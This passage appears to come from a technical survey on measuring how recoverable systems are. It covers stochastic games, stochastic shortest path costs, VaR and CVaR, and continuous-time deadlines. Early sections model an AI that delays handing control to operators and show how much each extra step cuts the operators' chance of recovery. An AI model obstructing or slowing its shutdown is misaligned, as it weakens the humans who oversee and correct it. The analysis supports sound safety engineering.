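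Which players are in a coalition can matter more than how many there are. In an example by Chen and colleagues with three players and four states, players 1 and 3 together can reach a target state from the start with probability at least 0.5. Players 1 and 2 cannot guarantee any positive probability of reaching it, because player 3 controls a state on the way and can choose to stay there.

In the three-state model, whether ⟨⟨operators⟩⟩ P≥0.95 [F safe] holds in Degraded depends on how long the AI can keep the operators from taking over.

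| The AI in Degraded | Return probability that the operators can guarantee |
|---|---|
| hands over at once | 0.984 |
| can act for one more step | 0.934 |
| can act for ten more steps | 0.589 |
| can keep control forever | 0 |

An obstructive AI would use its extra steps to carry on, and each step multiplies the operators' chance of recovery by 0.95. One extra step is enough to push that chance below the 0.95 threshold. An engineer who calculates the human-only probability as if the AI were already gone therefore assumes an immediate handover, which a system with a slow or unreliable shutdown does not provide.

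The algorithm computes these values using Bellman equations that take a maximum in the coalition's states and a minimum in all others. The games are also determined, which means that if a coalition cannot guarantee a probability of at least q, the remaining players have a strategy that keeps it below q. When a check fails, the designer can therefore look for a specific strategy that obstructs recovery.

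Linear programming finds the best return probability in an MDP in polynomial time, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for these games. Value iteration works in practice, although Chen and colleagues stop it with the same unreliable test that programs often use for MDPs. They also consider a query for whether some coalition within a budget can meet the bound, given a price for each player. An engineer could use it to find the cheapest group of people and backup systems that is enough for recovery, though this problem is NP-hard.

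*Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025) applies stochastic games and rPATL to verifying world models. The main obstacle is obtaining the game, because the methods in PRISM-games assume an explicit transition model (*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). If the game includes human operators and an AI, somebody has to write down every action each of them might take.

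A coalition's members may also be less coordinated than the calculation assumes. When players move at the same time, PRISM-games treats a coalition as a single player. *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this assumption matters. Two robots must push an object through a sliding door, each choosing left or right, while an opponent decides which side is open. They succeed if both choose the open side, try again if both choose the closed side, and break the object if they choose different sides. Robots that share a secret coin can always agree on a random side, so they eventually succeed with probability 1.

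Without a shared coin, each robot has to randomise separately. If each picks a side with probability 1/2, then each attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, leads to another attempt with probability 1/4 and breaks the object with probability 1/2. Their overall chance of success is (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3, and Brice and colleagues report that no other pair of strategies improves on this if the opponent can respond to it. They also show that deciding whether such a team can succeed with probability 1 is NP-complete, whereas the two-player version can be solved in polynomial time. The problem does not arise if the players take turns, as in rPATL. It could matter for two control rooms that lose contact during an emergency.

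### Choosing a reading

The right reading depends on the decision it supports. An engineer deciding whether a hazard should exist at all needs the best-policy number, because a state from which no policy can recover calls for a different design. Someone forecasting next month's losses needs the number for the task policy that will be running. For a learning system with a restricted set of actions, the every-policy number is attractive because it holds whatever the system learns to do.

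The human-only number is the one to use for deciding how far to rely on an AI. It measures the recoverability that remains if the AI crashes, makes mistakes or will not help, without requiring a prediction of which will happen. The best-policy number is unsuitable because it may include the AI's own help as a safeguard against the AI's failure. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) similarly judges an action's reversibility by the authority and tools of a named actor.

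A natural objection is that this reading is too strict for systems that only machines can repair. No human can reach a rover stuck in a Martian crater, and a fault in a power grid may spread faster than any operator can react. A rule requiring human-only recovery with probability 0.95 would forbid such systems, including some plainly worth having.

Part of the objection assumes that "human-only" means "by hand". The rover's operators can send it commands, so they can use its motors even if its planning software has failed. Recovery counts as human-only if the means of achieving it don't depend on the AI whose failure is at issue. If the operators in the three-state model had a separate, well-tested program for restoring the system, they could restore it with probability 1 without the AI's cooperation. The sensible way to apply the human-only reading to a power grid is to count humans and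 independent machines together, provided the machines wouldn't fail for the same reason as the AI.

In some cases, nothing independent of the AI can make the repair. The human-only number is then correctly low, because the system depends on the AI. This counts against the AI if the operators could once repair the fault but lost the skill or the equipment when the AI took over, because introducing the AI then made the system less recoverable. If no one could ever repair the fault, the AI has not reduced recoverability.

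The objection therefore shows that no single threshold for human-only recoverability suits every system, but it doesn't show that calculating human-only recoverability is a mistake. Where human-only recoverability is low and the operators cannot raise it, they have to rely on protection before the excursion. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends requiring more evidence and independent review before actions that are harder to repair. In a model, the corresponding step is to limit the probability that the task policy ever enters a state from which only the AI could return.

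## Expected cost and expected time of recovery

Two systems can both be certain to return to the safe set but take very different amounts of time to do so. An engineer planning for this needs the expected recovery cost, which is the mean total cost accumulated until the system returns. If every step has a cost of 1, this equals the expected recovery time.

Minimising this mean is called the stochastic shortest path problem. In the ordinary version, a traveller chooses a road at each junction. In the stochastic version, the choice determines only the probabilities of where the traveller goes next, and the aim is to reach the destination with probability 1 at the lowest mean cost. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, trace the problem to Eaton and Zadeh, who wanted to intercept a randomly moving target as quickly as possible on average.

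### The Bellman equation for cost

Let J(s) be the lowest expected cost of return from state s, and c(s, a) the cost of taking action a there. Then

J(s) = 0 if s is safe

J(s) = min over actions a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · J(s′) ] otherwise

In the three-state model, J(Lost) is infinite because every step there costs 1 and none leads back. Any action that might lead to Lost therefore has infinite expected cost, which rules out *repair* and *carry on*. The remaining action, *restore*, gives J(Degraded) = 1 + 0.9 · J(Degraded), so J(Degraded) = 10, the mean number of steps found earlier for this action.

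Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis call a policy proper if it reaches the destination with probability 1 from every state. They prove that the equation has a unique solution and that value iteration finds it from any starting values. Their two main conditions are that at least one proper policy exists and that every improper policy has infinite cost from some state.

The three-state model violates the first condition because no policy returns from Lost. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld point out in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) that ordinary value iteration then fails to converge, even if the system can avoid the dead ends. If the iteration starts from zero, the value of Lost rises by 1 per round, so the estimated cost of repair stays below that of restore for about the first 500 rounds. An algorithm can avoid this problem by first running the graph search for almost-sure recovery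 and deleting the states and actions that the search discards.

Zero-cost actions can violate the second condition. Suppose the system can also wait in Degraded at no cost. The equation becomes J = min { 1 + 0.9J, J }, which every value of J up to 10 satisfies. Waiting forever has a total cost of 0, so the lowest-cost policy never returns to the safe set. Bertsekas and Yu (2013) warn of both problems in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, for models with cycles of zero or negative cost. The simplest safeguard is to assign a positive cost to every step outside the safe set.

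### Why a risk of loss makes the mean infinite

Under repair, 60 out of every 61 excursions return, usually after one or two steps. PRISM still reports an infinite expected cost, as it does whenever the probability of reaching the target is below 1. Its documentation describes this as a design choice. A run that never reaches its target usually accumulates cost forever, and always does if the cost is time.

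For an MDP, the same page gives a rule with two halves:

- The minimum expected cost is finite exactly when the maximum probability of return is 1.
- The maximum expected cost is finite exactly when the minimum probability of return is 1.

From Degraded, the minimum is 10 and the maximum is infinite, so the formula R≤15 [F safe] is false there if it has to hold for every policy. To make the maximum finite, the designer has to block repair as well as carry on, because repair can still lose the system.

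The rule applies only to finite models, because in infinite ones returning with certainty does not guarantee a finite expected return time. In *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Bertsekas (2017) therefore requires a proper policy to finish in a finite expected number of steps.

A finite bound on expected cost therefore requires almost-sure recovery and is just as sensitive to small modelling errors. A one-in-a-billion chance of breakage at each attempt would raise restore's expected cost from 10 to infinity.

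If the bound holds, it also limits the chance of a long delay. By Markov's inequality, a recovery that takes 10 steps on average has at most a 10% chance of taking 100 steps or more. Under restore, the actual chance is about 3 in 100,000.

But the mean gives little information about moderately long recoveries. *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem* (Piribauer, Sankur and Baier, 2022) gives the standard formulas for a process that incurs cost k per step and finishes with probability p at each step. The mean is k/p and the variance is (k/p)² · (1 − p). For restore, the standard deviation is about 9.5 steps, almost as large as the mean, and about one recovery in seven takes 20 steps or more. Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk measure this tail directly.

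### Averaging over successful returns

One way to get a finite expected cost for repair is to average only over the runs that return to safety, which gives the conditional expectation E[cost | F safe]. Each repair attempt leaves the Degraded state with probability 0.61, so the mean is 1/0.61, or about 1.64 steps.

*Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) suggests using conditional expectations to find the worst-case mean cost of a repair mechanism, given that the failure it handles has occurred. A mean time to repair calculated from a log of completed repairs is also a conditional mean, because repairs that never finished have no duration to record.

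The conditional mean is a dangerous target for choosing policies, though. Consider a policy that repairs once and, if the system is still degraded, carries on forever without another repair. It returns with probability only 0.6, but every successful return takes exactly one step. Its conditional mean of 1 is lower than repair's 1.64 because it abandons every system that needs a second attempt.

Baier and colleagues give an example in which the best policy exploits this effect. The process starts with a coin toss. On heads, it collects a reward r and finishes. On tails, it can finish with nothing or gamble, and each gamble earns 1 but has an even chance of ending in failure. To maximise the mean reward over the runs that finish, the policy should gamble r + 2 times before finishing, because runs that finish with a small reward lower the mean and failed runs don't count towards it. The best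 choice on tails therefore depends on r, even though the process can no longer collect it.

This dependence makes conditional expectations harder to optimise than ordinary ones. The policy may need to count. Baier and colleagues prove that deciding whether the maximum conditional expectation exceeds a given threshold is PSPACE-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely. Their algorithm for computing the maximum takes exponential time.

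*Partial and Conditional Expectations in Markov Decision Processes with Integer Weights* (Piribauer and Baier, 2019) also studies the partial expectation, which includes failed runs in the average but counts each as 0. This suits a reward received only on arrival, because maximizing it still favors policies that arrive. It does not suit costs, because the Carry on policy, which never returns, has a partial expected cost of 0, the lowest possible.

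### Putting a price on loss

The other way to get a finite number is to assign a fixed penalty C when the system is lost and stop counting there. Kolobov and colleagues motivate this with the example of a traveller who remembers only on the day that there is a concert in another city. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time, while a cheap flight with a connection might not. The cheap flight is still the sensible choice, because missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket.

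Repair loses the system with probability 1/61, so its expected cost is 1.64 + C/61, where C is the penalty for losing the system. Restore costs 10 regardless of C. The two expected costs are equal at C = 510, and repair has the lower expected cost below that.

| Policy in Degraded | Probability of return | Mean steps over successful returns | Mean cost with penalty C |
|---|---|---|---|
| restore | 1 | 10 | 10 |
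| repair once, then restore | 0.99 | 4.94 | 4.9 + 0.01C |
| repair | 0.984 | 1.64 | 1.64 + C/61 |
| repair once, then carry on | 0.6 | 1 | 8.8 + 0.4C |

Choosing C is a value judgement. Setting it at 300 treats losing the system as no worse than spending 300 steps degraded, which may be right for a pump with a spare in the storeroom but indefensible for a machine whose failure could kill someone. The preference changes at C = 510, so somebody has to decide whether C is above or below that. It is often easier to calculate this switching point first, because people who cannot agree on an exact value for C may still agree that a loss is far worse than 510 degraded steps.

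A model with no explicit penalty for loss still implies a value of C. PRISM's convention amounts to an infinite C, while a model that stops counting at loss and adds no charge sets C to 0. Discounting also implies a value. PRISM's *Reward-based properties* manual page describes a discount factor d, which multiplies a cost incurred at step i by dⁱ. If every step in Lost costs 1, the discounted total from there is 1/(1 − d), which is 100 for d = 0.99 and 1,000 for d = 0.999. Repair has the lower expected cost at d = 0.99 and restore has the lower expected cost at d = 0.999, with the change at about d = 0.998. An engineer who picks 0.99 because it is customary therefore selects repair, the riskier policy.

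A penalty can also make a recoverable state look worse than a lost one. This happens when the only way back is so costly and unlikely to work that its expected cost exceeds C. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up and incur the penalty whenever that has a lower expected cost. In the three-state model, giving up would have a lower expected cost than repair for C below about 1.67. This option is reasonable when the loss is a concert ticket or a cheap machine. If the safe set protects people who have no say in the decision, the operator should not be able to abandon them by accepting a penalty.

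### Ranking or limiting the risk

Some losses seem too severe to be given any finite cost. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of climbing Everest, where every route carries some risk of death and so has an infinite expected cost. They propose first maximising the probability of success, then choosing, among the policies that achieve this maximum, the one with the lowest average cost over successful runs. Maximising the probability of success first prevents a policy from being preferred because it fails in hard cases and so leaves them out of the average.

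They also prove that any sufficiently large finite penalty selects the same policies, though they know of no principled way to find one in advance. In their experiments, a penalty of 500 was enough on every benchmark problem, and this method was at least ten times as fast as the two-stage method. In the three-state model, 500 would fall just short of the 510 needed.

Giving probability absolute priority can be too cautious. If restore succeeded only once in a million steps, this rule would still require choosing it over repair to remove a 1.6% risk. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) instead limits the probability of failure to ε and minimises cost among the policies that meet this limit. This is threshold recovery with p = 1 − ε and cost as the objective.

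With ε = 0.01, the policy with the lowest expected cost in the three-state model repairs once and then restores, and it takes 4.9 steps on average until return or loss. Otsubo expresses optimal policies as random choices between deterministic ones, and such a choice does equally well here. The engineer could choose repair with probability 0.61 or restore with probability 0.39 at the start of the excursion, and then keep to that choice throughout.

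No value of the penalty C makes this compromise the only policy with the lowest expected cost. Always repairing has the lowest expected cost when C is below 510, and always restoring does when C is above 510. At exactly 510 all three policies tie, although their risks of loss range from 0 to 1.6%. In an example by Kolobov and colleagues, two policies both have an expected cost of 3 when the penalty is 4, but one always reaches its goal and the other fails half the time. An engineer with a definite limit on the probability of loss should therefore state that limit directly instead of adjusting C to meet it.

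### The cost of recovering and the harm done meanwhile

So far each step has cost 1, whatever the system does. In practice, two different things are costly. The system may do harm as long as it is outside the safe set, for example by leaking a chemical, and the recovery itself uses labour, parts or energy. A cost function can include both:

c(s, a) = h(s) + k(a)

Here h(s) is the harm per step in state s, and k(a) is the cost of action a. PRISM supports this directly, since it lets the user attach costs to both states and transitions and sums them along each run.

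The best policy depends on the balance between the two. The table sets restore's own cost to zero. Its last column gives the penalty above which restore has a lower cost than repair.

| Harm per step | Expense per repair attempt | Repair, before the penalty | Restore | Switching penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.64 | 10 | 510 |
| 1 | 4 | 8.20 | 10 | 110 |
| 10 | 0 | 16.4 | 100 | 5,100 |
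| 10 | 4 | 23.0 | 100 | 4,700 |

When the leak is severe, restore is expensive because it is slow, and only a very large penalty for loss can justify it. A maintenance department that counted only its own expenses would miss the cost of the delay. It would treat restore as free and repair as costly, and so choose restore however bad the leak was.

Adding harm and expense together also requires a common unit, and choosing that unit is a second value judgement. The choice matters most when the harm and the expense fall on different people, as when the operator pays for parts and the neighbours breathe in what leaks. PRISM allows several named cost structures in one model, so an engineer can bound the harm and the expense separately.

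One policy must then meet both bounds, and checking each minimum separately does not show that one does. In the table's second case, suppose the mean harm until return or loss may be at most 5 and the mean expense at most 3. Repair meets the harm limit, with a mean harm of 1.64, and restore meets the expense limit, with a mean expense of 0. No policy meets both, even by mixing the two actions, because reducing the mean harm to 5 takes about 0.98 repair attempts on average, which brings the mean expense to 3.9.

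## Cost budgets and the worst recoveries

Two recovery policies can have the same mean cost and very different worst cases. Suppose a plant can deal with a degraded machine by overhauling it, which always takes 10 steps, or by swapping one part. The part is in stock 99 times in 100, and the swap then takes 1 step. Otherwise the plant has to order the part, and the recovery takes 901 steps. Both policies take 10 steps on average. A plant that could survive a stoppage of 50 steps but not one of 900 should choose the overhaul, although a limit on the mean cost would allow either policy.

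### Setting a budget

The most direct remedy is to limit the cost of each recovery. A budgeted property requires the system to return, with probability at least p, before its total cost exceeds c:

P≥p [F cost≤c safe]

When every step costs 1, the cost-bounded property is the step-bounded formula F≤c safe. In the three-state model, always repairing returns the system to safe within 10 steps with probability 0.984, compared with 0.651 for always restoring. A lost system counts as missing its budget, so the property is useful even for repair, whose expected cost is infinite.

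Engineers often know the probability they need and want to find the budget. Ummels and Baier (2013), in *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models*, call this a quantile query, where p is fixed and the goal is to find the smallest c that makes the property true. They learned from colleagues who build operating systems that this is the natural way to pose the problem, for instance to find the smallest energy supply that lets a platform finish its tasks with probability above 0.98. The property can be required of the best policy or of every policy. In Degraded, no finite budget is enough for every policy, because a policy that always carries on never returns.

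Under the best policy, the smallest budgets from Degraded are 3 steps for p = 0.9, 4 for 0.95, 13 for 0.99 and 35 for 0.999. No finite budget is enough for p = 1. Restore is certain to work eventually, but after any given number of steps there is some chance it has not worked.

The policy that achieves a 0.99 probability of recovery within 13 steps restores for the first six steps and then repairs, because repair is the better action once seven or fewer steps remain. About 9.4 in 1,000 excursions miss the budget, and 8.7 of those end in Lost. The budgeted property counts a lost system and one that recovers a step late as the same failure, so an engineer who optimises for it alone may get a policy that is risky in its final steps.

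To find the budget, Ummels and Baier compute the best probability of return within 0, 1, 2 and more units of cost, and stop when it reaches p. They first check that p is achievable at all, since otherwise the search would never end. If the best probability q of eventual return is above p, they prove that the budget is at most

k · n · c_max · mⁿ

where n is the number of states that the system may pass through on the way, c_max is the largest cost of a step, and m is the largest denominator among the transition probabilities. The factor k grows slowly as p approaches q. For p = 0.99 in the three-state model the bound is 500 steps, although the search ends at 13.

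The method can take exponential time because of the term mⁿ. For Markov chains, Ummels and Baier give a faster method that runs in polynomial time if the individual costs are small. An algorithm similar to a shortest-path algorithm solves queries with p equal to 0 or 1 in polynomial time, even in an MDP.

An engineer can also set several budgets at once. In *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*, Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014) consider requirements such as arriving within one time limit in half of all cases and within a longer one in 95% of them. In the three-state model, suppose the system must return within 1 step with probability at least 0.5, and within 60 steps with probability at least 0.985. Restore alone fails the first requirement and repair alone fails the second, but repairing once and then restoring meets both, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.989.

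The budgets may also limit different costs, such as time and fuel. For non-negative costs, Randour and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the model and exponential only in the size of the query, which is usually short. They also prove that no algorithm solves the general problem with several kinds of cost if costs can be negative.

### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

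Value-at-risk (VaR) is a quantile under another name. For a cost X and a share t of worst cases,

VaR_t(X) = the smallest v such that Pr(X > v) ≤ t.

The 5% VaR is therefore the smallest budget that the policy meets with probability at least 0.95, regardless of how far the other runs exceed it. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) accounts for the size of those overruns because it is the mean cost over the worst share t of runs.

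The definition of CVaR needs some care when costs come in whole steps. The 5% VaR of the part swap is 1. Averaging over the runs that cost more than 1 gives 901, but those are only the worst 1%. Averaging over the runs that cost at least 1 gives 10, but those are all the runs. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, show that a careless definition of this kind can even move in the wrong direction as the share changes. The correct definition includes just enough of the runs that cost exactly the VaR to fill the share. With v = VaR_t(X),

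CVaR_t(X) = (1/t) · [ Pr(X > v) · E(X | X > v) + (t − Pr(X > v)) · v ].

For the part swap this gives (0.01 × 901 + 0.04 × 1)/0.05 = 181.

| Policy | Mean cost | Return within 10 steps | 5% VaR | 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| overhaul | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| part swap | 10 | 0.99 | 1 | 181 |
| restore | 10 | 0.651 | 29 | 38.4 |
| repair | infinite | 0.984 | 4 | infinite |

Repair has a far better VaR than restore, although it loses one system in 61 and restore loses none. Out of 1,000 excursions under repair, about 39 last more than 4 steps, which is fewer than the 50 allowed at the 5% level. About 16 of those 39 never return. VaR does not depend on how long these 16 last, but CVaR averages over them and is therefore infinite.

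With a finite penalty C on loss, the VaR of repair is still 4, however valuable the lost system is, but the CVaR becomes finite, at about 4 + 0.33C. Restore then has the lower CVaR when C is above about 105, whereas it has the lower expected cost only when C is above 510. Losses weigh much more heavily in CVaR because they make up a third of the worst 5% of runs but only a sixtieth of all runs.

VaR can reflect the losses if the share is smaller. At 1%, VaR is infinite for repair and 44 for restore. But the share has to be below the probability of loss, so the engineer needs to know roughly what that probability is beforehand.

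VaR can also mislead when an engineer adds up the VaRs of several machines. Suppose six machines each need a part swap, independently of one another. Each has a 5% VaR of 1, but the 5% VaR of the total is 906 rather than 6, because there is a 5.9% chance that at least one part is out of stock. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, describe this defect as a failure to reward diversification. CVaR avoids it, because the CVaR of a total never exceeds the sum of the separate CVaRs. Křetínský and Meggendorfer repeat a verdict from finance that VaR is "seductive, but dangerous", which seems fair for recoveries that can end in loss.

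### Computing the worst recoveries

*Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path* (Meggendorfer, 2022) presents methods for minimising the CVaR of the total cost of reaching a goal, without discounting or a time limit. Meggendorfer believes they are the first such methods to be provably correct. He assumes that some policy reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state, so the methods suit almost-sure recovery but not threshold recovery.

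The three-state model violates this assumption, but the remedies for expected cost also work here. The modeler can either delete Lost and the actions that risk it, or end the run with a penalty C when it reaches Lost. With the penalty, losing the system counts as reaching the "goal", and the answer depends on C.

For a Markov chain with a cost of 1 per step, Meggendorfer's formula is short. Let n be the VaR, p_n(s) the probability of being in state s after n steps, and e(s) the mean remaining cost from s, which is 0 once the run has reached the goal. Then

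CVaR_t = n + (1/t) · Σ p_n(s) · e(s).

Under restore, 4.7% of excursions are still going after 29 steps, and these last another 10 steps on average. The 5% CVaR is therefore 29 + (0.0471 × 10)/0.05 ≈ 38.4.

In an MDP, the policy affects both terms, and reducing one can increase the other. In one of Meggendorfer's examples, the action with the lowest VaR and the lowest mean does not have the lowest CVaR. Its VaR would stay the lowest no matter how long its slowest runs took.

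The best policy may also need a very large memory. Meggendorfer constructs a model in which runs arrive at a decision point in batches, one batch every few steps. There the policy chooses between an action with a lower mean and a safer one with a better worst case. Runs in the early batches finish before the VaR whichever action the policy takes. Runs in the late batches all belong to the worst share, so the action with the lower mean is best for them. The safer action is best for one batch in between, which straddles the boundary. The policy has to count steps to recognise that batch, and the number of steps can be exponential in the size of the model.

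Once a run has lasted beyond the VaR, the best policy simply minimises the mean remaining cost. Both of Meggendorfer's algorithms rely on this:

- The linear programming method guesses the VaR n. It then finds the action probabilities for the first n steps that bring a share 1 − t of runs to the goal in time and leave the others with the lowest mean remaining cost. It repeats this for each n.
- The value iteration method keeps, for every state, the whole set of achievable trade-offs between the probability of arriving within n steps and the mean cost remaining after them. It builds the trade-offs for n + 1 steps from those for n steps.

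The VaR never exceeds the CVaR, so either method can stop when n passes the lowest CVaR found so far. Both take exponential time in the worst case.

Meggendorfer tested a prototype on an ordinary desktop computer and set the worst share at 10%. In the grid models, a robot has to reach its charging station but must stand still whenever a wandering janitor comes close. The other two models describe communication protocols.

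| Model | States | Lowest mean | Lowest 10% CVaR | Time for the mean | Time for CVaR, linear programming | Time for CVaR, value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, width 4 | 1,270 | 6.7 | 11.0 | under 1 s | 2 s | under 1 s |
| Grid, width 32 | 12,796 | 35.9 | 40.8 | 15 s | over 1 hour | 221 s |
| FireWire | 138,130 | 166.2 | 167.0 | 3 s | out of memory | 3 s |
| WLAN | 87,345 | 48.0 | 62.3 | 1 s | out of memory | 1 s |

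Value iteration was by far the more practical method. It took no longer than computing the mean on the two protocols, and about 15 times as long on the widest grid. The gap between mean and CVaR ranged from almost nothing for FireWire to 64% for the smallest grid, and an engineer could not have told from the mean alone whether a model's gap was small or large. None of the models describes recovery from a fault, and with a few thousand to a hundred thousand states, they are still small compared with what a real plant would need.

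The problem is easier if the cost depends only on which final state the system reaches, for example full recovery or recovery with permanent damage. Křetínský and Meggendorfer show that linear programming then finds the best CVaR in polynomial time.

### Changing the plan partway

A plan with the lowest CVaR at the start of an excursion can look wrong later, even if nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose losing the system costs 150 and the operators of the three-state model want the lowest 5% CVaR. Always restoring gives a CVaR of 38.4, always repairing gives 53.2, and restoring for 29 steps before switching to repair gives 32.9. The 4.7% of excursions that last beyond 29 steps all belong to the worst 5%, so from then on only their mean cost matters, and repair has the lower mean (4.1 against 10).

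Suppose the system is still degraded after 29 steps. If operators recalculate the 5% CVaR at that point, they again get 53.2 for repair and 38.4 for restore, so they abandon the plan and keep restoring. If they always do this, the CVaR at the start of the excursion is 38.4 instead of the planned 32.9.

This is called time inconsistency, and *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) shows how it arises when a planner reapplies the same risk measure at each stage. Both calculations are correct, but the original plan is based on the worst 5% of all excursions, while the later calculation is based on the worst 5% of the few that have already lasted 29 steps.

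Gagne and Dayan describe two ways to avoid the conflict. One is to commit to the original plan, which amounts to changing the share as the run unfolds. In their example, an agent that starts out caring about the worst 10% of outcomes has a 10% chance of reaching a bad state. If it gets there, it should use a share of 100%, which is the ordinary mean, because the outcomes from that state make up the entire worst 10%. The operators above should likewise move from 5% to 100% by step 29.

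Computing a good plan by tracking the share in this way is difficult. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that an established method of this kind can choose a bad policy and overestimate its value. In one case, where a higher CVaR was better, the method predicted a CVaR of 100 for an action whose true CVaR was 0. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to errors in evaluating the chosen policy. They also construct an MDP in which no single policy is best for every initial share.

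The other way is to use a nested risk measure, which applies CVaR one step at a time. The nested cost J of a state is the cost of the next step plus the CVaR of J over the possible next states. This approach is attractive because it leads to a Bellman equation much like the one for expected cost, and to policies that depend only on the current state, as *Risk-Averse Stochastic Shortest Path Planning* (Ahmadi, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) shows.

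But the resulting number can be very pessimistic. Each attempt to restore leaves the system in Degraded with probability 0.9, so the worst 5% of next states are all Degraded. The equation becomes J = 1 + J, which has no finite solution. At a share of 5%, the nested cost of restore is therefore infinite, like that of repair, so it can't be used to choose between them. The nested cost of restore is finite only for shares above 90%. Ahmadi and colleagues had claimed that the nested cost is always finite if every policy has some chance of reaching the goal within a fixed number of steps. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) contradicts this claim with an example of the same form as restore, and the calculation for restore supports the paper's conclusion.

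Even a finite nested cost is hard to interpret, because it compounds the pessimism of every step and does not correspond to any particular share of recoveries. Gagne and Dayan give a case in which a nested planner accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely small chance of losing 5. Nesting also does not fully guarantee consistency over time. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) points out that when several policies are equally good by nested CVaR, some may still be inconsistent.

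Su and colleagues recommend a compromise called entropic value-at-risk (EVaR). For a cost X it is the smallest value, over all β > 0, of

(1/β) · log( E[e^(βX)] / t ).

The exponential gives long recoveries extra weight. Like ordinary CVaR, EVaR is computed once for the whole run, but if every policy eventually ends the run, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. In the three-state model with a penalty for loss, operators who recalculate in Degraded therefore have no reason to change their plan. However, EVaR gives a more cautious figure than CVaR. For restore, the 5% EVaR is about 55 steps, compared with a CVaR of 38.4.

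*Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports an argument for the inconsistent measures, that they are easier to specify. A plant manager can understand the requirement "the worst 5% of recoveries take at most 40 steps on average", and an auditor can check it against a log. A nested cost has neither advantage. CVaR from the start of the excursion therefore seems the better choice for an automatic controller that will follow its plan. If people may intervene partway, the engineer should calculate the CVaR of what they would actually do, which is 38.4 in the example.

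### When the mean is enough

A bound on expected cost is enough when one budget covers many small, independent recoveries, because short recoveries offset long ones. Suppose a company restores 1,000 machines a year, each taking 10 steps on average with a standard deviation of about 9.5. The yearly total has a mean of 10,000 steps and a standard deviation of 300, so it exceeds 10,500 in about one year in twenty. Planning for the worst 5% of each recovery would mean reserving 29,000 steps, nearly three times what the company needs.

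The number of recoveries needed for a predictable total depends on the tail of the distribution. Part swaps have the same mean as restores but a standard deviation of about 90 steps, so the company would need about 89 times as many of them for an equally predictable total. Independence matters even more, because if one faulty software update degrades all 1,000 machines and they all recover at the same speed, the total is as unpredictable, relative to its mean, as a single recovery.

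A single large recovery has no repetitions to average over. Ahmadi and colleagues note that expected cost is meaningful only if the law of large numbers applies, and Meggendorfer gives a Mars rover's route and a retirement savings plan as examples where it does not. The same is true of a city restarting its power grid after a total blackout. The city should set a budget based on how long its hospitals can run on their own generators, and use CVaR to limit how badly a restart can go if it misses that budget.

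Averaging also assumes that the system can continue after a high-cost recovery. A company can make up for a slow repair with a faster one later, but once a machine is lost, it has no later recoveries to offset the loss.

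## Recovery deadlines in continuous time and over signals

A step in a Markov decision process is one transition, with no set duration, so a hospital that needs its power back within three hours cannot rely on a guarantee of return within three steps. If each repair attempt takes ten minutes and each restore attempt takes two hours, three steps last half an hour under a policy that only uses repair and six hours under one that only uses restore.

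A continuous-time Markov chain (CTMC) models how long the system stays in each state. It gives each transition a rate R(s, s′) instead of a probability, and *Continuous-time Markov chains* (Parker, 2011) treats each rate as the parameter of an exponential distribution. The system waits in state s for a random time, with a mean of one divided by the total rate of leaving s, and then moves to s′ with a probability proportional to R(s, s′).

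*Probabilistic Model Checking*, a set of lecture slides by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, gives the probability that an event with rate λ happens within time t as 1 − e^(−λt). If the only way out of Degraded is a repair that finishes at a rate of 0.5 per hour, the mean repair time is 2 hours, and the system returns within 8 hours with probability 1 − e^(−4), or about 0.982.

### Checking a deadline in a continuous-time chain

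Continuous stochastic logic (CSL) adapts PCTL to these chains. The main difference, according to the *Roadmap Document on Stochastic Analysis* (2012), is that the time bounds can be real numbers. The formula P≥0.95 [F≤8 safe] looks the same as before, but the 8 is now a duration in the model's implicit time unit, so it means 8 hours if the rates are per hour. Without time bounds, CSL reduces to PCTL, according to *Bisimulations and Logical Characterizations on Continuous-time Markov Decision Processes* (2012).

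The standard method for computing the probability of meeting a deadline is uniformisation, which turns the chain back into one with steps:

1. Make the safe states absorbing, so that a system that returns and leaves again still counts as having returned.
2. Choose a rate q at least as high as the total rate of leaving any state, and imagine a clock that ticks at random, q times per hour on average. At each tick the system moves from s to s′ with probability R(s, s′)/q, and otherwise stays where it is.
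3. Compute x_n, the probability of return within n ticks, exactly as for an ordinary Markov chain.
4. Average x_n over the number of ticks in t hours, which has a Poisson distribution with mean qt:

Pr(return within t) = Σ over n of e^(−qt) · (qt)ⁿ/n! · x_n

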